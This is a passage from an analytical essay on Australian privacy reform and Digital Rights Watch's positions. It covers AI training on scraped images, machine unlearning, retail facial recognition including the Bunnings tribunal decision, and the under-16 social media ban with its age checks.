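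Next the developer trains a model on the photo, again without asking. If the website's owner trained the model instead, that would be a secondary use. The review's right to object is the obvious protection in either case, but the draft omits it and doesn't expressly require consent for unexpected secondary uses. The family would have to rely on the fairness test, which would at least cover information that companies acquired before the law changed.

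The model probably won't reproduce the photo. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, using the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images, and found only about a hundred near-copies. A family photo that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be copied. If the model did produce a recognisable image of the girl, the draft would treat generating and recording it as collection, and she could request erasure if the developer counted as a large digital platform. If someone deliberately used the tool to make a humiliating fake of her, she might already be able to sue that person under the tort.

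### Can the reforms work for AI?

The law firm Sparke Helmore notes in *Data scraping and AI* that developers argue they can't build these models without scraping. They couldn't contact everyone who appears in billions of images, many of whom they couldn't name. Floreani's principle avoids this problem because a fairness test doesn't require asking each person. But it could also permit training that many people would object to. A regulator might decide that using old forum posts to teach a model grammar is fair, especially if the developer removes names first.

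In *Global* (2026), Amnesty International calls on governments to ban standalone generative AI systems built through unlawful web scraping, which it defines as the bulk collection of training data from the web. The ban would rule out most of today's chatbots and go much further than Digital Rights Watch's 2023 request that developers disclose their sources.

Erasure is harder because deleting a photo from a company's dataset does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The model holds no separate file to delete, since each training example slightly alters a vast number of shared numerical settings. Retraining without the photo would solve the problem, but it is very expensive. Researchers are developing cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is hard to verify that they remove every trace. The draft bill excuses companies from erasure when it is "technically impossible or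 infeasible", and would apply only to platforms above a revenue or user threshold, according to PPC Land's *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels* (2026). Digital Rights Watch had warned in 2023 that companies might exploit a similar exception for "reasonable steps". The Ring settlement suggests a stronger remedy, destroying the model, but few regulators would order this over one photo when millions of people use the model.

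Stricter rules could also protect the companies that Floreani most wants to weaken. A start-up that can't scrape or buy data has to compete with firms that already hold plenty of it and can ask their own users for more. Some evidence from Europe supports this. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, while the supplier market became 17% more concentrated, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Applying the fairness test to old data would reduce the incumbents' advantage, but they would probably keep the models they had already trained. The 2023 submission criticises their head start but doesn't address whether regulation might extend it.

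Digital Rights Watch also proposes collective data governance, in which communities or public bodies decide how organisations may use data. The submission recommends the work of legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data about one person also helps companies make predictions about others who resemble them. A patient who shares medical records may affect how an insurer treats strangers with the same condition, who never had a chance to refuse. The submission also mentions data trusts, whose trustees manage data on behalf of a group, and Indigenous protocols for AI.

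These ideas are better suited to web-sized datasets than individual consent is, since a trust could negotiate for thousands of people at once. But they appear only in a reading list at the end of the submission, not among its recommendations. The charity doesn't explain who would choose the trustees, or what would happen to a member who disagreed with them.

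## Facial recognition, age checks and the growth of surveillance

Floreani's 2022 essay *The New Privacy Paradox* complicates the usual assumption in campaigns for privacy reform that stronger privacy helps people with little power. It starts from a complaint Floreani made about an older academic, in which privacy worked in his favour twice. Floreani had deleted messages at his request that might have supported their account, and they never learned the outcome because the university's process was confidential.

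Floreani still defends the right to privacy, but objects that powerful people keep their own information private while demanding everyone else's. Workforce Australia, the government's employment service, expected welfare recipients to disclose illnesses, disabilities and caring duties, and could cut off payments to those who refused. Rental applicants may have to provide full bank statements and years of employment history, though most never learn their landlord's name. Floreani also describes disproportionate surveillance of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and a data breach that exposed the details of almost 10,000 asylum seekers, who waited six years for a compensation order.

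In each case, surveillance burdens people who are in no position to refuse it. Floreani asks what consent means when refusing would mean not "being able to afford to eat". They go too far in claiming that wealthy people would never have to give the government such intimate details, since tax officials and courts can demand a great deal from anyone. But wealthy people rarely have to hand over this information in order to eat.

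The essay is less clear about when universities should make exceptions to confidentiality. Universities keep complaints confidential partly to protect complainants and people who are wrongly accused. Floreani proposes no rule for when a complainant should learn the result, and looks instead to forms of justice that don't rely on police and prisons. Floreani calls surveillance a key tool of state violence and connects the fight for privacy with prison abolition. In its AI submissions, Digital Rights Watch asks the government to limit what police do with technology, but never calls for abolishing prisons or replacing the police.

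### One-to-one and one-to-many facial recognition

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a string of numbers, known as a faceprint or template. It then measures how similar two faceprints are and reports a match if the score passes a set threshold. One-to-one matching checks a face against a single stored image to confirm a claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone or uses an automatic passport gate. One-to-many matching compares a face with a database of faces to find out who the person is. It can be used on people who haven't said who they are and may not know they are on camera.

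Facial recognition software makes more false matches when it compares each face with more people. Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking one stranger for another. A phone makes a single comparison, so a stranger who picks it up has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. A shop with 1,000 people on its watchlist makes 1,000 comparisons for every customer, which raises the chance of a false match to about 0.1%. If 10,000 people shop there each day, staff will receive about ten wrong alerts a day. If five people on the watchlist also come in and the system recognises four of them, ten of that day's 14 alerts will be wrong. The shop could reduce false matches by requiring a closer match, but the system would then miss more of the people on the watchlist.

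Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces in one-to-one tests, though the gap varied widely between algorithms.

In a 2022 submission, Digital Rights Watch called for a ban on all facial recognition and other biometric surveillance until Australia had strong human rights protections. In a 2023 submission, it asked for strict limits on one-to-one systems and a ban on one-to-many systems "which enable real-time and/or mass surveillance". Floreani was the contact for both submissions. Digital Rights Watch objected that Australia had no specific limits on facial recognition and regulated biometric data only as one kind of sensitive information under the Privacy Act. It also cited the Australian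 Human Rights Commission's 2021 call for a moratorium on high-risk uses, including policing.

The charity didn't explain why the two types deserved different treatment, but there are good reasons. A bank customer who uses their face to log in knows about the check, and the bank can offer them a password instead. A shopper may not know about a one-to-many system, and can avoid it only by staying out of the shop. One-to-one systems still need limits because a failed match can lock someone out of a service, which is most serious for the welfare recipients and renters in Floreani's essay.

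The proposed ban's scope is unclear. Detectives who compare a photograph of a robber with a database of driver's licences are using one-to-many recognition, but not in real time, and people could disagree about whether a single search is mass surveillance. The precedents are also weaker than they look. San Francisco and Maine restrict government bodies, not shops. Illinois regulates private companies' use of biometrics, but by requiring consent and letting people sue. The charity didn't mention a closer precedent in Portland, Oregon, which since 2021 has barred businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

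### Bunnings, Kmart and The Good Guys

In June 2022 the consumer group CHOICE investigated 25 large Australian retailers and found that Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys were using facial recognition on customers. More than three in four Australians didn't know businesses did this. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned in CHOICE's *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology in stores* that even a perfectly accurate system would lead towards mass surveillance.

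Digital Rights Watch joined Electronic Frontiers Australia and the Australian Privacy Foundation in a complaint to the privacy regulator. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA complains to OAIC about retailers' use of facial surveillance* reproduces the text, which lists no individual authors. The three groups accepted that retailers had to protect staff and prevent theft, but doubted that this justified scanning everyone. They argued that a sign at the door is not consent, and that the systems also scanned children, who couldn't legally consent. They also argued that customers couldn't be expected to read The Good Guys' privacy policy, which ran to more than 5,800 words, before buying a fridge.

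Kmart and Bunnings paused their systems the following month, CHOICE reported. Kmart still defended the technology as a way to prevent crimes such as refund fraud, according to iTnews' *Bunnings, Kmart hit pause on in-store facial recognition*.

The regulator ruled against Bunnings in 2024. OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool* says that the company captured the face of every person who entered 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021, probably hundreds of thousands of people. In 2025 Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind also ruled against Kmart. Kind argued in *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society?* that the two decisions didn't amount to a ban, because the Privacy Act doesn't single out particular technologies.

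Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider such decisions afresh, to overturn the ruling. The company had substantial evidence of danger to its staff, much of it reported in Information Age's *Bunnings gets go ahead for facial surveillance*. A manager in Box Hill, a Melbourne suburb, dealt with threatening or abusive behaviour every two or three days, and another in Broadmeadows estimated about one violent or aggressive incident a day. The shops sell axes and screwdrivers and have several entrances, and the top 10% of repeat offenders account for at least 66% of the value stolen. The tribunal also accepted that approaching a dangerous person at the entrance is safer than confronting someone already carrying stolen goods, according to OHS Reps' *Bunnings wins appeal to use facial recognition*.

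In February 2026 the tribunal overturned the central finding that Bunnings needed customers' consent. The Privacy Act allows an organisation to collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with unlawful activity affecting its business. King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* explains that Bunnings had to show only that its belief was reasonable, not that scanning was objectively necessary. The tribunal considered whether the system was suitable, whether a less intrusive alternative existed, and whether the benefits were proportionate to the loss of privacy. It gave weight to the fact that, when a person didn't match, the system deleted their data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

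But the tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had failed to assess the privacy risks properly in advance, tell customers what it was doing, or describe the system in its privacy policy. One sign said only that video surveillance "may include facial recognition". The tribunal also rejected the argument that holding information for a few milliseconds didn't count as collecting it. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* says the same reasoning could apply to AI developers who process personal data without saving a copy.

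The three groups were therefore right about the poor signs in their 2022 complaint, but they didn't anticipate how Bunnings would win. They noted that the Act has exceptions to consent but didn't examine whether any applied.

The tribunal's decision depended largely on how it defined the problem. Bunnings' security manager conceded that people who weren't in the database caused the "vast majority" of incidents, and that a face mask defeated the system. The regulator wanted to judge the system against all crime in the shops, in which case these limitations would have counted heavily against it. The tribunal considered only known repeat offenders, the group the system was designed to catch. It cited the many matches and alerts as evidence that the technology worked, but these don't measure how many assaults it prevented. Comparing similar stores with and without the system would be more informative.

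Staff reviewed and discarded the false matches that occurred, according to InDaily Queensland's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). In the illustration above, a careful reviewer could stop all ten wrong alerts before anyone approached a customer. But this protection depends on the reviewer, who has to judge quickly and may come to trust the software.

The regulator didn't appeal the Bunnings decision. In OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, Kind called it a useful case study and not "a green light" for other retailers. OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* reports that the share of Australians who consider facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. The tribunal will hear Kmart's case in early 2027.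 Kmart has a harder argument to make, because refund fraud costs money but doesn't usually put staff in danger.

Bunnings wants to bring facial recognition back. Meg Webb's *Bunnings ID face-to-face* reproduces a 2026 news report in which the company cites a 253% rise in "threatening situations" at its Tasmanian stores over three years but doesn't define the term. The academic critics in Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* fear that other shops will follow. Before the tribunal's decision, Tom Sulston, Digital Rights Watch's head of policy after Floreani, argued in Information Age's *Retailers still using facial recognition tech* that the regulator's rulings proved retail theft and fraud weren't serious enough to justify the technology. The tribunal's decision means he can no longer rely on the Bunnings ruling to support that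 argument.

The ban that Digital Rights Watch proposed in 2023 would have stopped Bunnings however strong its evidence was. The best argument for such a rule is that if tribunals judge each retailer separately, every one of them might have a reasonable case, and together they could make it impossible to shop without being scanned. But a ban would have a downside for shop workers, who are often poorly paid and can't choose who walks in, so Floreani's concern for people without power applies to them as well as to customers.

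Employers can also put workers under surveillance. In the 2022 submission, Digital Rights Watch argued that automation often intensifies work instead of replacing it, as managers use wearable trackers and rostering software to monitor people and make them work faster. It quoted the researcher Lauren Kelly, who wrote that many workers "are being forced to work like robots". The charity offered little data on how common this was in Australia, so it asked the government to investigate before writing new laws. It doubted that extending the Privacy Act to employee records would be enough. A warehouse operator could handle those records lawfully and still use them to set an exhausting pace.

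### Age checks and the under-16 ban

Age assurance is any method of checking or estimating a user's age. A website can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a photo of the user's face, or infer it from their online activity. Unlike facial recognition, facial age estimation doesn't need to identify the person, and the provider can delete the image immediately.

Digital Rights Watch opposed compulsory age checks well before the social media ban. It worked with Scarlet Alliance, which represents sex workers, and Assembly Four, a collective of sex workers and technologists, to seek changes to the 2021 online safety law. In June 2021 the government asked eSafety, the online safety regulator, to plan compulsory age checks for pornography. In 2023 the government decided not to proceed, and Digital Rights Watch claimed the decision as a victory in *Campaign win against age verification*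 (2023). The *Government response to the Roadmap for Age Verification* (2023) described the available technology as immature and a risk to privacy and security.

Just over a year later, parliament passed a law to stop children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. According to Mediated Trust's *Australia banned under-16s from social media*, the bill passed in barely a week, with 24 hours for public submissions. Digital Rights Watch called the inquiry a "sham consultation". In its submission, Digital Rights Watch (2024) strongly opposed the bill, asked the government to shelve it, and argued that better privacy protection for people of all ages should come first.

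Floreani has opposed the ban under their own name. In a Guardian article on 1 April 2026, they wrote that the government had chosen an approach that "ignored experts, created new risks, and predictably, isn't working". They described it as "doomed to fail from the outset", but called for "bold regulatory intervention" against large technology companies.

The ban affects adults because a platform has to assess all its users to find those under 16. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *An age ban on social media is unworkable* predicted that all Australian users would have to provide information about their age, but some don't need to do anything. A platform can safely assume that someone who opened an account in 2008 is over 16. This is still an age check based on personal data, and the user may not notice it. The Australian Human Rights Commission, quoted in Index on Censorship's *Australia's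 disproportionate response to online harms* (2025), warned that the ban normalises "invisible profiling" as well as identity checks and creates large new datasets.

Facial age estimation is least helpful near the legal limit. Briefly's *Australia wants to sell its social media ban to the world*, a summary of a Guardian analysis, notes that the software is less accurate for 14- and 15-year-olds. A platform could accept only faces that look at least 18, but it would then reject many 16- and 17-year-olds and some young-looking adults, who would need another form of proof.

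Parliament added safeguards. Platforms can't make government identification the only way to prove age, under an amendment described in *No Digital ID* (2024), an article from the conservative Christian site The Daily Declaration. They must also destroy information collected for an age check once they finish using it. These rules reduce the danger, but they don't protect data from theft before a company deletes it. Index on Censorship cites a breach in which the stolen data included images of government identity documents.

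Supporters of the ban have a serious case. Many platforms already set a minimum age of 13, and communications minister Anika Wells said the law gives children "36 more months to learn who they are" before platforms influence them. A national rule can also help parents who struggle to act alone. A child may be left out of friends' conversations if only their family forbids Instagram, but loses much less if nobody in the class has an account. Age limits are popular abroad too. Mediated Trust's *Summer Reflections on Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Laws* reports 74% support in a British poll, although 140 academics and advocates signed an open letter against the Australian proposal.

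The ban took effect on 10 December 2025, and the early results were poor. An eSafety study found that more than 81% of children aged 10 to 15 were still using social media three months later, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Most Australian Teens Still On Social Media Three Months After Ban*. About half said platforms had never checked their age. Most used social media as often as before, and their parents knew less about it. But the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, a drop of about one-fifth. Account ownership is a better measure of compliance than use, because the law restricts accounts and children can still watch many videos without logging in.

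These figures support Floreani's claim that the ban wasn't working in early 2026, but not that it was bound to fail. Terry Flew-style optimism about enforcement aside,
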